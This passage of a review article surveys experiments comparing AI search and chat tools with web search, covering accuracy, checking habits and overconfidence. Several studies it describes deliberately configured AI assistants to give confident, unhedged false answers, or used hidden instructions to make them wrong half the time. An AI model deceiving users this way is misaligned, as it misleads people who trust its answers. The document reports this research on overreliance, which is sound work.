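| Four or more | 11 | 0 | 11 |

All 51 people chose the car that the tool's replies pointed to, so as a group they were exactly as accurate as the AI. Among those who sent one query, 23 got a wrong reply, and most of them had pasted the task's question into the box. The seven who got a right reply tended to have put the question in their own words. People who sent four or more queries probably asked for the measurements separately, which the model could supply correctly. They seem to have avoided the error by how they asked rather than by checking a wrong reply, since nobody who received one later asked about a particular car or measurement.

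After the five tasks, both groups gave the reliability of their results similarly high ratings (p = .91). Spatharioti and colleagues take this as a sign that people with the AI tool hadn't noticed its errors. That is plausible, but the rating covered all five tasks, so someone who noticed an error in one task might still have given the tool 4 out of 5. The researchers didn't ask people how sure they were of each choice.

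The 47% figure comes from one question about one car, and the interval around it reflects variation between people but not between questions. The question also came last, after four rounds in which the tool had usually been right. Checking the tool's answers was unusually hard because it gave no sources and the obvious way to test an answer was to ask again. By contrast, someone reading an AI Overview has links on the same page.

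The published statistics also imply that the groups were uneven, with only 29 people using the search engine and 51 using the AI tool. Ten of the 90 recruits are unaccounted for. If some people gave up on the slower search tasks, those who stayed may have been more persistent than average, which would raise the search engine group's accuracy. The groups were similarly accurate on the easy tasks, which suggests that this effect wasn't large, and it could hardly explain a gap of 46 points.

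Averaged over all five tasks, accuracy was about 86% with the AI and 92% with search. This comparison means little because the researchers chose to make one task in five misleading. A separate calculation is needed to find the AI's break-even reliability, the share of answers it must get right for its users to be as accurate as search users. In a second experiment, Spatharioti and colleagues tested whether highlighting doubtful figures would prompt people to check them.

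### Finding health services

In *Assessing the Capability of Large Language Models*, Simmich, Ross and Russell (2025) randomly assigned 97 adults in Queensland, Australia, to use either Google or the free version of Microsoft Copilot, which searches the web before it answers. Between November 2024 and January 2025, participants read five short scenarios about people in rural and regional areas and did eight tasks, none of which was deliberately designed to mislead them. One scenario concerned Hamid, who uses a wheelchair, can't drive and has heard of a payment called Mobility Allowance. Participants listed what they would need to know to tell whether he qualified, then found a phone number he could call, given that he struggles with English.

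Average accuracy across the eight tasks was 68.2% with Microsoft Copilot and 65.9% with Google. Copilot users did clearly better on two tasks. Among them, 84% correctly named the service that handles aged care applications, compared with 58% of Google users, a difference of 26 percentage points (8 to 42). They also listed an average of 4.67 of the six conditions for Mobility Allowance, compared with 3.43 for Google users, a difference of 1.24 (0.49 to 1.91).

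People using Microsoft Copilot may have done worse than those using Google when the answer was an exact detail. For Hamid's phone number, 64% were right with Copilot and 79% with Google. For the contact details of a travel subsidy agency, the figures were 40% and 50%. When asked to find a nearby mental health centre, 53% gave a fully correct name and address with Copilot and 69% with Google. Any one of these differences could be due to chance. Across the three tasks, 52% of answers were fully right with Copilot and 66% with Google. This is more suggestive, but still only a hint, because grouping tasks after seeing the results tends to exaggerate a pattern. Having to find somewhere nearby doesn't seem to explain the difference by itself, because the two groups did about equally well at finding nearby aged care providers.

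The scoring probably favoured Microsoft Copilot. Two physiotherapists marked the answers without knowing which tool each person had used. They gave points for correct information but deducted none for wrong information, so someone who named one suitable service and two unsuitable ones lost nothing. The median answer was 158 characters long with Microsoft Copilot and 65 with Google, perhaps because people could paste in the AI's reply. A longer answer has more chances to include something correct, especially in the task that asked for six conditions. The scores therefore measure whether people obtained the right information but not whether they also picked up false information, so they can't measure overreliance.

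Microsoft Copilot users were more accurate than the tool was by itself. When the researchers pasted the scenarios into Copilot three times, two months before the experiment, it averaged 58.2%, ten percentage points below its users. People may have opened the sources, rephrased their questions or tried again after a poor reply, but none of this helped anyone who got a wrong answer about the Toyota. However, three trials are too few for a reliable comparison, and Microsoft may have improved the tool in the meantime. In the same pretest, the paid AI search tools were substantially more accurate than the free ones. Simmich and colleagues chose Copilot because people could use it without an account, so the near-tie with Google applies to one of the weaker AI search tools of late 2024.

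Some people in the Google group may also have read AI answers. Google had introduced AI Overviews in Australia that October but showed them only to logged-in users. The researchers told the Google group to use a private browser window but couldn't check whether they did. If some saw AI Overviews, the two groups were more alike than the researchers intended. This is now a much larger problem for such comparisons, because ordinary Google searches often return an AI Overview.

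### Medical questions with search and chat side by side

Mayerhofer and colleagues let their 22 participants choose between web search and a chatbot, and the participants thought aloud while they worked. The chatbot ran on GPT-3.5 and gave no sources unless asked. The previous section covers the results on antioxidants, traction and melatonin. A fourth question, whether sealants prevent tooth decay, was the easiest. The share of participants who got it right rose from 77% before searching to 100% afterwards.

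The table below covers all 88 sessions, one per person per question. The last column shows the expected accuracy if it depended only on the mix of questions, not on the choice of tool.

| Tool used | Sessions | Accuracy | Expected from the questions alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search only | 26 | 77% | 67% |
| Chat only | 17 | 76% | 82% |
| Both | 45 | 47% | 50% |

Using both tools no longer looks harmful once the questions are taken into account. People used both mostly when they were struggling, and 29 of those 45 sessions were on antioxidants or traction, which most people got wrong. The remaining differences are one to three sessions each. The experiment found no evidence that either tool was better, but it had too few people to detect anything other than a large difference.

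In 16 of the 26 search-only sessions, people considered where a page came from before trusting it. Nobody did this in the 17 chat-only sessions, and only one person checked the answer at all, by asking the chatbot which studies supported it. That person got the right answer. People who switched from search to chat usually did so because the links hadn't given them what they wanted, while those who switched from chat to search mostly did so to check the chatbot's answer.

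Checking didn't make people more accurate. Across the 88 sessions, there was almost no correlation (0.03) between using at least one checking tactic and answering correctly. One reason may be that people checked most on hard questions. Another may be that the web was a poor place to check these questions. Bink and colleagues later found that extracts saying a treatment helps outnumbered those saying it doesn't.

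After searching, people's confidence varied little between questions, although their accuracy varied widely. Mean confidence was between 5.0 and 6.0 out of 7 on all four questions, while accuracy ranged from 14% on traction to 100% on sealants. People were slightly more confident about traction than about melatonin, which 95% got right. The published averages don't separate results by tool, so this mismatch may not be due to the chatbot.

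*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) summarises another experiment, by Kim and colleagues in 2024, which did find that people were less accurate overall with AI. Participants answered medical questions with or without an AI and were free to look elsewhere. Those with the AI checked other sources less, and those who searched the web were more accurate than those who didn't.

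### Political and debated questions

Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) compared chatbots with search engines on political questions in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*. In their main experiment, 1,147 UK residents each researched two of four topics (climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid-19 policy) using either an internet search engine or one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a Mistral model). Before and after their research, they rated their agreement with 16 statements, half of them true, on a 7-point scale. The two topics each person didn't research served as a comparison.

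Doing research made people better at telling true statements from false ones. The average gain was 0.26 (95% interval 0.19 to 0.32), measured in the statistical model's units, not points on the 7-point scale. The gain was 0.02 larger with a chatbot than with search (interval −0.09 to 0.13).

The best estimate is therefore almost no difference, but the experiment doesn't quite establish that the tools are equivalent. The researchers decided in advance that differences between −0.05 and 0.05 would be negligible. To show equivalence, the interval would have to fall inside that range, as with Bink and colleagues' copilot. Instead it extends well beyond the range on both sides, which the researchers mistakenly treat as support for equivalence. Relative to the average gain, the chatbots could have been about a third worse than search or about 50% better. The UK AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots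 inform or misinform voters?*, a summary for general readers, describes the gains as almost exactly equal, which is true of the estimates but leaves out this uncertainty.

The outcome measure also mixes accuracy with confidence. A two-point rise on a true statement could mean that someone became surer of what they already believed (5 to 7) or that they changed their mind (3 to 5). The chatbots in this experiment generally didn't search the web, and the search engines may have shown AI summaries, so the results apply only loosely to today's tools.

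In a separate experiment with 1,711 people, Luettgau and colleagues instructed GPT-4o either to support each user's existing beliefs or to argue for a randomly chosen side. People gained about as much from these versions as from the standard one (difference 0.03, interval −0.06 to 0.12). This result is mildly reassuring about slanted answers, although Xu, Dash and colleagues did shift people's attitudes with one-sided summaries. They measured opinions about products and policies rather than belief in factual statements.

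In *AI chatbots and political learning*, Taylor and Richey also measured confidence. They ran two survey experiments, one on US crime rates and one on vaccine safety, and assigned people to ChatGPT, Google or no outside help. ChatGPT users learned more than people without help and were confident in what they had learned, but they did not differ substantively from Google users in learning or confidence. If ChatGPT made people overconfident, Google apparently did so to a similar extent.

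*Search or Chat?* (Yu and Karatoprak Ersen, 2026) compared a search engine with a chatbot running GPT-5 mini. The researchers assigned 194 people to use one or the other to read about a debated claim, such as that bottled water should be banned. Participants listed arguments for and against the claim before and after reading, and explained their own position. The researchers counted the new arguments and scored the explanations for coherence and range of views. They expected chatbot users to do worse on both, partly because earlier experiments by Melumad and Yun, with 10,462 participants, had found shallower knowledge after using a language model. Neither measure differed significantly between the groups. Most people have already heard the arguments about topics such as school uniforms, so the topics may have been too familiar for either tool to add much.

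### Speed against checking

How much time people save with an AI tool depends on the task. They saved about half their time on the car comparisons, where one reply could replace several lookups, and about 9% on the political topics, which took 17.9 minutes in total with a chatbot and 19.8 with search. Yu and Karatoprak Ersen found that chatbot users spent longer than search users. A question such as whether social media is good for society has no obvious stopping point, and a chatbot makes it easy to keep asking.

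People reading a list of links can notice that sources disagree even if they aren't looking for disagreement. When an AI tool gives them a single figure, they have to decide to check it. One participant in Mayerhofer and colleagues' study went back to the chatbot because "reading everything seems too much".

Users can often skip checking sources without harm. Kaiser, Kaiser and colleagues (2025), in *A New Era of Online Search?*, gave practical search tasks to a representative sample of 1,526 Americans and tracked how they used either ChatGPT or Google. ChatGPT users consulted far fewer web sources, but they were faster and more likely to find the correct solution, presumably because the AI's answers were good enough. Participants still said they preferred Google.

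People using AI search tools are less accurate on the questions the AI gets wrong. *ChatGPT vs. Google* (2023) was an early example of this pattern. It was a randomised experiment with 95 people, according to The Decoder's *Study compares ChatGPT's and Google's search performance and user experience*. People with a ChatGPT-like tool were faster on every task and about as accurate overall, but did worse on the fact-checking tasks. They also rated the quality of their information higher than Google users did. In a 2024 experiment by Si and colleagues, which Yazan and colleagues also summarise, people judged claims faster with ChatGPT's help than by reading Wikipedia passages. They were about as accurate on average, but less accurate when ChatGPT's explanation was wrong.

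In the car experiment, people with the AI tool saved 1.8 minutes per task and spent an average of about 50 seconds per query, so one extra query to check each answer would have left roughly half the time saved. Repeating the same question would not have helped, because the researchers had set the tool to give the same reply to the same words. Asking separately for the 4Runner's cargo space with the seats folded would probably have exposed the error. But nothing in the first four tasks suggested that checking was worthwhile, and people would have had to check all five to catch the one bad reply.

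Checking an AI answer against another source helps only if that source is more reliable. Yazan and colleagues asked 199 people six factual questions and showed them a chatbot's answer to each. Half the answers were deliberately wrong. Participants could use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the sites they visited. About 28% visited no sites. Participants who visited a larger number of ordinary websites were no more accurate than those who visited fewer.

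The researchers chose questions on which sources conflict, which may explain part of that result. One question was which South American country has the second-highest plant biodiversity. They counted Colombia as the correct answer, but a Wikipedia page ranked Venezuela above it, so a careful reader who checked the chatbot's wrong answer could find it confirmed there.

Yazan and colleagues suggest consulting a second AI as a way to check answers, but the evidence for that advice is weak. People who visited other AI tools more often were more accurate, yet the same person was no more accurate on questions where they consulted more AI tools. The people who sought out a second AI may have already been better at this kind of question.

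In *Cognitive ease at a cost*, Stadler, Bannert and Sailer randomly assigned 91 university students to research nanoparticles in sunscreen with either ChatGPT or Google. Students who used ChatGPT reported less mental effort but explored the topic in less depth. Depth matters more when someone is deciding whether to use the sunscreen than when they are looking up a phone number.

### Health and everyday questions compared

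The table gives accuracy with each tool where the experiments reported it. The differences are AI tool minus search, with 95% intervals. An odds ratio above 1 favours the AI tool.

| Study and tools | Questions | AI tool | Search | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatharioti and colleagues: GPT-3.5 or Bing | Four easy car choices | 95.3% | 92.3% | Odds ratio about 1.7 (0.6 to 4.8) |
| Same | Car choice the model tends to get wrong | 47% | 93% | −46 points (about −60 to −26) |
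| Luettgau and colleagues: three chatbots or internet search | Telling true political statements from false | – | – | 0.02 (−0.09 to 0.13), average gain 0.26 |
| Simmich and colleagues: Microsoft Copilot or Google | Name the aged care application service | 84% | 58% | 26 points (8 to 42) |
| Same | List the Mobility Allowance conditions (of 6) | 4.67 | 3.43 | 1.24 (0.49 to 1.91) |
| Same | Find telehealth physiotherapy clinics (of 2) | 1.47 | 1.40 | 0.07 (−0.22 to 0.34) |
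| Same | Find nearby aged care providers (of 2) | 1.20 | 1.12 | 0.08 (−0.27 to 0.42) |
| Same | Identify the right travel subsidy | 86% | 80% | Odds ratio 1.6 (0.5 to 5.2) |
| Same | Find a phone number for Hamid | 64% | 79% | −16 points (−33 to 3) |
| Same | Find a nearby mental health centre | 53% | 69% | Odds ratio 0.5 (0.2 to 1.1) |
| Same | Find the travel subsidy agency's contact details | 40% | 50% | −10 points (−29 to 10) |
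| Mayerhofer and colleagues: chat only or search only, by choice | Whether four treatments work | 76% | 77% | 0 points (about −27 to 23) |

On everyday questions, AI tools saved time, and people were about as accurate as with ordinary search engines or more accurate. The exception was the car question, which was chosen because the model got it wrong. The results on health are more mixed. Microsoft Copilot and Google users were about equally good at finding services, and people did badly on two of the four treatments whatever they used. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people were less accurate with the AI than without it.

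The type of question may matter more than the subject. AI tools did well at pulling together conditions or comparing familiar products, but less well when the answer depended on one exact detail, such as a phone number or a car's cargo volume with the seats folded. Both health and everyday searches can involve such details. Whether a treatment works is a different type of question, because no single page settles it and the searcher has to weigh conflicting evidence.

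The number of right answers lost to an AI error also depends on how well people would do without the AI. With Bing, 93% of people found the right car, so nearly everyone who accepted the AI's error could have found the right answer without it. Most people answered the question about traction for back pain incorrectly even with good links, so fewer people had a right answer to lose to an AI error. The average loss of accuracy can therefore look smaller on a hard medical question than on a car comparison, even though each wrong answer may do more harm.

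None of these experiments had the same people answer both health and everyday questions with the same tool. The models also ranged from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 mini, so some of the apparent difference between the two kinds of question may come from the models.

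## Experiments on wrong AI answers and people's confidence

Well before AI summaries existed, psychologists were asking whether looking things up makes people overconfident. Marcoccia and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Fisher, Goddu and Keil, which found that searching the internet led people to overrate how well they could explain things. In 2021, Ward reported that people who had used Google to answer general knowledge questions overestimated how much they would know without it.

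The usual explanation is that people mistake information from a partner or a tool for their own knowledge. Part of the support for this comes from a 2011 paper by Sparrow, Liu and Wegner. A large replication project later repeated one of the paper's experiments, which tested whether hard questions make people think of computers, and didn't get the original result. That experiment didn't measure confidence, so the failed replication weakens the explanation more than it weakens the 2015 and 2021 findings.

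Those findings concern how much people think they know in general. For AI summaries, it is more useful to measure how confident people are in an answer they have just taken from the AI, and whether they are less confident when it is wrong.

### Fewer people say "I don't know"

Marcoccia and colleagues asked people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Some participants could consult an AI, while the others relied on memory alone. Everyone could leave a question blank or write "I don't know", and the researchers counted both as abstentions.

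The five studies had 3,132 participants in total. In Study 1a (314 people), participants could send each question to a live AI, which failed to reply about 10% of the time. Study 1b (310 people) avoided these failures by showing one of three replies saved from Study 1a. Studies 2 (812 people) and 3 (843 people) also paid half of the participants for accuracy. In Study 4 (853 people), the AI's reply appeared automatically beside every question, much like an AI summary on a search results page.

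| Study | Abstained, no AI | Abstained, AI | Right, no AI | Right, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2, no payment for accuracy | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2, payment | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3, no payment | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3, payment | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4, no payment | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4, payment | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

The percentages are shares of all six questions, so the remainder is wrong answers. In Study 4 without payment, people relying on memory got 38% of the questions wrong, and people shown the AI's reply got 92% wrong. About 33 points of that increase correspond to the fall in abstentions. The other 20 points correspond to a fall in right answers, so some people shown the AI's reply must have given up an answer they knew or could have worked out, rather than only guessing where they would otherwise have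 abstained.

Most people seem to have just copied the AI's replies. Two of the 18 saved replies contained an answer that counts as correct on the researchers' own marking list (that a cartoon turtle is green, and that the uniform is white). Someone who copied every reply could have scored about 11%, close to what the unpaid AI groups scored.

People were no more sceptical of advice they hadn't requested. They abstained as rarely in Study 4, where the advice appeared automatically, as in Study 3, where they had to request each reply. Accuracy was about 3 points lower in Study 4, but this difference could be due to chance. This matters for search because AI summaries also appear there unrequested.

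The questions were unusual, and the AI was a fairly weak model, Step 3.5 Flash. When the researchers tried GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on the hardest question, about a character's car, but were often right on the others. The study doesn't show whether abstention would fall as far with an AI that is usually right, though the fall would then do much less harm.

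### Confidence in a wrong answer

Only Study 2 measured confidence. After each question, participants rated their confidence in their answer from 0 to 100. Without payment, average confidence was 29.6 for people relying on memory and 75.9 for people who could consult the AI, a difference of 46 points (95% interval about 41 to 52). Accuracy was 18 points lower with the AI (about 15 to 21).

If the ratings are read as percentages, people without AI were almost perfectly calibrated on average, with 30% confidence and 28% accuracy. People with AI were overconfident by 66 points. Paying them for accuracy reduced this to 56 points, mostly by making them more accurate. Few, if any, studies in this literature show a larger effect on calibration, but the researchers chose questions to make the AI fail.

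In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave participants seven puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. In the best-known example of this kind of puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants in the AI group could consult ChatGPT on each puzzle. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer about half the time and the tempting wrong one otherwise, with a short explanation in both cases.

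In the first of three experiments, 359 people solved puzzles in a laboratory. Those without AI answered 45.8% correctly. Those with AI answered 71.0% correctly on puzzles where the AI was right and 31.5% on puzzles where it was wrong. They consulted the AI on just over half of the puzzles. When they consulted it and its answer was wrong, they followed it about 80% of the time.

Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people accept the AI's answer with little scrutiny. The accuracy figures fit this description, but they don't measure how much people thought before accepting an answer. Someone who works on a puzzle for two minutes, gets stuck and then believes the AI's plausible explanation would produce the same accuracy data as someone who never tried.

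At the end, the AI group rated their overall confidence at 77.0% and the group without AI at 65.3%, a difference of 11.7 points (about 7 to 17). Some of that difference was justified, because the AI was right on about half of the puzzles and the AI group's accuracy averaged roughly 51%, about 5 points higher than the other group's. Overconfidence was therefore about 26 points with AI and 20 without it, a much smaller difference than in the film study.

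More worryingly, people's confidence hardly responded to the number of errors. The AI got puzzles wrong at random, so some people saw more wrong answers than others. Each extra wrong answer should have lowered a person's accuracy over the seven puzzles by about 5.6 points. Confidence fell by 1.1 points for each (interval for the change −2.9 to 0.6), so it fell by at most about half the expected drop in accuracy, and possibly not at all.

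In the third experiment, 450 people online rated their confidence after every puzzle. Their confidence averaged 82.2% when the AI was available and 77.5% on a single puzzle without it. They were about equally confident whether the AI was right or wrong.

### When people can check the evidence

In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*, Møller, Pierri and colleagues (2026) gave participants the source videos, whereas participants in the film and puzzle experiments had little to check the AI against. They analysed answers from 917 people in the US and UK to questions about news and history videos, such as how many suspects in the 2025 Louvre robbery had received preliminary charges. Each of the three rounds had three questions and three videos, and each answer was in one of the videos. Some people got videos of about a minute or less, and others got longer ones of up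 to about four minutes.

A third of the participants had only the videos. The rest also had a chat assistant, running on Google's Gemini 3 Flash, that could process the videos. For half of this group, the assistant was meant to be accurate throughout. For the other half, it was meant to be accurate for two rounds, then switched without warning to plausible false answers in the third, when only about 9% of its replies were accurate. The researchers had told it to sound certain and never hedge, which probably made its errors harder to spot than ordinary mistakes.

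The researchers recorded whether each person had watched the part of the video with the answer. Accuracy for the longer videos was as follows.

| | Watched the relevant part | Didn't watch it |
|---|---|---|
| Videos only | 86% | 50% |
| Helpful assistant | 93% | 85% |
| Deceptive assistant | 81% | 17% |

The pattern was similar for short videos. Compared with no AI, access to the deceptive assistant lowered accuracy by 9 points among people who had watched the relevant part and by 29 points among those who hadn't. Access to the helpful assistant raised it by about 3 and 27 points, respectively.

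These comparisons are not fully random, because people chose what to watch. Without the AI, just over a quarter of the answers on longer videos came from people who skipped the relevant part, and some of them may have skipped it because they already knew the answer. With the AI, most people skipped it. Splitting the results this way also leaves out part of the harm, since the assistant changed how many people watched the relevant part. Weighting the two columns by the number of people in each gives an accuracy on the longer videos of about 76% with no AI, 88% with the helpful assistant and a little over 40% with the deceptive one. The overall loss with the deceptive assistant, about 34 points, is larger than the loss in either column.

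A minority of people checked the assistant's answers against the videos. With short videos, people consulted the assistant and then watched the relevant part for 7.9% of answers in the helpful group's last round and 15.7% in the deceptive group's. With longer videos, the shares were 9.9% and 13.8%. Some people evidently noticed that something was wrong, but for about half of the answers on longer videos, people in the deceptive round used the assistant and never opened a video.

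Average confidence was about 4.5 out of 5 whether people had no AI, the helpful assistant or the deceptive one. People were slightly less confident when they hadn't watched the relevant part, but the drop was about the same in every group. A few people became suspicious, but too few to change the average.

In the experiment by Møller and colleagues, as in the car experiment by Spatharioti and colleagues, the bad answers came after a run of good ones. Møller and colleagues therefore attribute their result to misplaced trust that people had built up, which is a fair description of how most people would encounter an error in an AI summary.

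### Payment and feedback

If people accept wrong answers out of laziness, paying them to be right should make them more accurate. Marcoccia and colleagues paid participants 10 cents for each right answer, deducted 10 cents for each wrong one and paid nothing when they abstained. Under this rule, participants can expect to gain money by answering only if their answer is more likely right than wrong.

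The researchers expected payment to make people abstain more, and expected AI to weaken this effect. In Study 2, where they explained the rule once at the start, payment made no clear difference to abstention with or without AI. In Study 3, they repeated the rule on every question, and abstention rose by 9 points without AI and 6 points with AI. Study 4 gave similar increases, though the one without AI could be due to chance. None of the three studies showed that AI weakened the effect of payment.

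Payment also made people consult the AI a little less, on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3 in Study 3. In each study, payment raised accuracy by 5 to 7 points among people with AI. But even in the paid groups, people with AI were right only about half as often as people without it.

Under the rule, they would also have lost about 39 cents per person with AI and 4 cents without it, based on the averages in Study 4. Writing "I don't know" six times would have cost nothing. These sums are small, and people might take more care over a medical decision, but the base payment for taking part was only 30 pence.

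In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, half of the participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned immediately after each puzzle whether they had been right. When these people consulted the AI and it was wrong, they rejected its answer 42% of the time, compared with 20% for the others. Their accuracy on puzzles where the AI was wrong rose from 31% to 46%.

With payment and feedback, people's accuracy without AI also rose, from 42% to 64%. Wrong AI answers therefore lowered accuracy by about 19 points with payment and feedback and 12 points without. The figures without AI come from one puzzle per person, so the difference between 19 and 12 could easily be noise. Payment and feedback mainly made people better at the puzzles, and there is no evidence here that they reduced the damage from a wrong answer.

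Feedback has a larger effect when an assistant is consistently bad. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly on physics and probability, and then discussed five of them with an adviser that argued for an assigned answer. In the first four conversations, the adviser was always right, always wrong or, in some experiments, right half the time. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. Participants were warned in the instructions that the adviser might be wrong and were told to think critically.

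In the third experiment, with 420 students, each person's fifth question was the one they had answered correctly with the most confidence. Among those who got no feedback, an AI that had been wrong four times in a row talked 48% of people out of the right answer, compared with 38% for an AI that had always been right. The difference could be due to chance, and sensible learning would have produced the opposite result. Among those who learned the correct answer after every conversation, the figures were 21% for the AI that had been wrong and 67% for the one that had been right.

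People with feedback had therefore learned which AI to distrust, though about one in five still followed its advice when it was wrong for the fifth time. People without feedback hadn't learned to act on the bad AI's record of errors. In the second experiment, which also gave no feedback, participants rated the bad AI as wrong more often than the good one (4.0 against 3.0 out of 7), but they followed the two about equally often (89% and 90% of the time).

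Someone who reads an AI summary about back pain rarely finds out whether it was right, so the results without feedback are closer to ordinary searching. In the third experiment, a one-line message stating only the answer changed 17% of minds overall, compared with 42% for a conversation. An AI summary gives reasons but doesn't let the reader raise objections, so its effect may be somewhere in between.

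### More confidence without more accuracy

People can also become more confident without becoming more or less accurate. In *It Matters How You Say It*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) asked 98 people to judge 40 factual claims as true or false, before and after optional advice. The advice came in eight styles, such as a plain statement of the key fact, a step-by-step explanation or a question to make people think. The researchers wrote the advice themselves, so it only imitates what an AI might produce.

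Average accuracy rose from 56% to 72%, and average confidence rose from about 0.7 to 1.5 on a scale from 0 ("unsure") to 2 ("very sure"). Confidence rose under every style of advice, including advice given as questions, which did not improve accuracy. Sabouri and colleagues conclude that advice can inflate certainty without improving judgment.

That conclusion is tentative for two reasons. Each style was tested on its own five claims, so a style may look useless because its claims were hard. Also, everyone who gave a second rating had reconsidered the claim, and no comparison group did so without advice, so some of the rise in confidence may come from the extra thought.

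Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 27 people visual puzzles. People first answered alone, then saw an AI's answer, and then saw an explanation of it. They could revise their own answer after seeing the AI's answer and again after seeing the explanation.

| | Alone | After the AI's answer | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
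| Accuracy | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Confidence (1–5) | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

The answer made people more accurate, while the explanation raised their confidence by only a fifth of a point. The group was small, and some of the explanations were heatmaps instead of text. In a later experiment by Cohen and colleagues on written logic questions, explanations from a language model did improve accuracy, so this pattern doesn't hold for every task. Still, because AI summaries nearly always include some explanation, the first result suggests one way they might raise confidence more than a bare answer would.

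### Why confidence rises in some experiments and not in others

When the AI answers were wrong, confidence rose by 46 points in the film study but stayed flat in the video study and in Bink and colleagues' AI Overview experiment. The table shows the main results on a scale from 0 (the lowest possible rating) to 100 (the highest). Its rows are ordered by starting confidence, from lowest to highest.

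| Experiment | What people had without the AI | Confidence without AI | Confidence with AI | Accuracy without and with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues, first experiment | First answer to a question they were unsure of | 21 | 76 | 51% and 47% |
| Marcoccia and colleagues, Study 2, unpaid | Memory | 30 | 76 | 28% and 10% |
| Sabouri and colleagues | First answer to a claim | 35 | 75 | 56% and 72% |
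| Shaw and Nave, first experiment | Their own reasoning | 65 | 77 | 46% and about 51% |
| Cohen and colleagues | Their own reasoning | 67 | 70 | 37% and 49% |
| Bink and colleagues, 2026 | List of links | 72 | 71 | 66% and 43% |
| Møller and colleagues, longer videos, deceptive assistant | Videos | About 88 | About 88 | About 76% and just over 40% |
| Jones and colleagues, third experiment | First answer to a question they were sure of | 95 | 81 | 100% and 71% |

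Across the experiments, confidence ranges from 21 to 95 without the AI but only from 70 to 88 with it, so most of the disagreement between experiments comes from how sure people were before using the AI or without it. People who had only a vague memory of a film started with low confidence and had more room to become confident. People with a page of links or a video to watch already felt fairly sure, and replacing that source with an AI left them about as sure as before.

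The two rows from Jones and colleagues are the most useful comparison because the questions, procedure and type of participant were much the same. Confidence rose by 55 points when people started unsure and fell by 14 when they started sure. Some of this change would have happened without any AI, because the researchers picked questions on which each person had given an extreme rating, and a second rating tends to be less extreme than the first. But that tendency wouldn't normally move ratings past people's average confidence, which was about 64% across all 30 questions, and people who started unsure ended well above that, at 76%.

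Older sources also raise confidence in people who start without an answer. In Mayerhofer and colleagues' study, people became much surer about traction for back pain after using web search and a chatbot, though most ended up with the wrong answer. In the 2022 featured-snippet experiment, a page of plain links raised confidence even when the links were evenly split. Taylor and Richey's ChatGPT users were not substantively more confident than their Google users. This evidence suggests that finding an answer makes people confident, and that it may not matter much whether an AI wrote it.

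#### Rating scales

The experiments used scales with 3, 5, 7 or 101 steps, so the conversion to a common scale is rough. Confidence in the video experiment was 4.5 out of 5, which left almost no room for an increase, so the flat result there doesn't rule out that AI tended to raise confidence. Participants had plenty of room to become less confident when the assistant began giving false answers, but they didn't. A lack of room also can't explain the flat result with the AI Overview, where average confidence was about 5.3 out of 7.

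The timing of confidence ratings may also matter. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, participants gave one overall rating at the end, which combined right and wrong answers. In the third, participants gave a rating after every puzzle, and confidence rose by about 5 points instead of 12. The two experiments also had different participants and different comparisons without AI, so the timing may not explain the smaller rise.

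#### Whether people could abstain

In the film study, people who wrote "I don't know" still rated their confidence, presumably close to 0. That lowers the average for the group without AI, where abstentions were common (17% of responses in Study 2). If every abstention had a rating of 0, the group's remaining answers would average about 36, still about 40 points below the AI group. Abstention therefore explains at most about 6 points of the 46-point gap between the groups.

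Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that asking for confidence ratings in Study 2 made people guess instead of abstaining. The abstention rate without AI was 17% in that study and between 32% and 44% in the unpaid groups of the other four, which didn't ask for confidence. The video and AI Overview experiments required an answer to every question, so their averages include people who might have preferred not to answer. Including them should lower average confidence in all groups, perhaps most in those without AI, so it can't explain why those groups were so confident.

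#### What the rating measures

When people copy an AI's answer, their confidence in it depends largely on how reliable they think the AI is. This would explain why confidence ratings fall in such a narrow range and barely differ between right and wrong answers. Someone who believes that AI tools are right about 75% of the time, and can't tell which answers are wrong, should report roughly 75% confidence. That person would be well calibrated with an AI that really was right 75% of the time. The film study found huge overconfidence because it gave such people an AI that was almost always wrong.

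The experiments therefore can't show how overconfident people are with the AI summaries they actually see, because that depends on how often those summaries are right. They do show that people's confidence is a poor guide to whether a particular answer is wrong.

### Flat confidence can still mean worse calibration

Even when confidence doesn't change, people can become more overconfident. In the video experiment, accuracy on the longer videos fell by about 34 points with the deceptive assistant, while confidence stayed the same. If a rating of 4.5 out of 5 means 88% sure, the gap between confidence and accuracy grew from about 12 points to 46. As with the wrong AI Overview, a different conversion from ratings to percentages would change both gaps but not the increase.

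Calibration can get worse even when confidence falls. In Jones and colleagues' third experiment, everyone began with a correct answer to the last question, and their average confidence was 95%. After getting the AI's response, only 71% had the right answer, but average confidence was still 81%. On average, people went from slightly underconfident to overconfident. Choosing a question that everyone had answered correctly made some fall in accuracy likely, but confidence fell only about half as much.

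In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, an answer that someone rated 10 points higher in confidence had 22% greater odds of being right, after controlling for whether the AI was right. Confidence hardly differed between right and wrong AI answers, so this link probably reflects people knowing which puzzles they found hard or which answers they had worked out themselves.

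## Experiments with citations, confidence highlighting and user training

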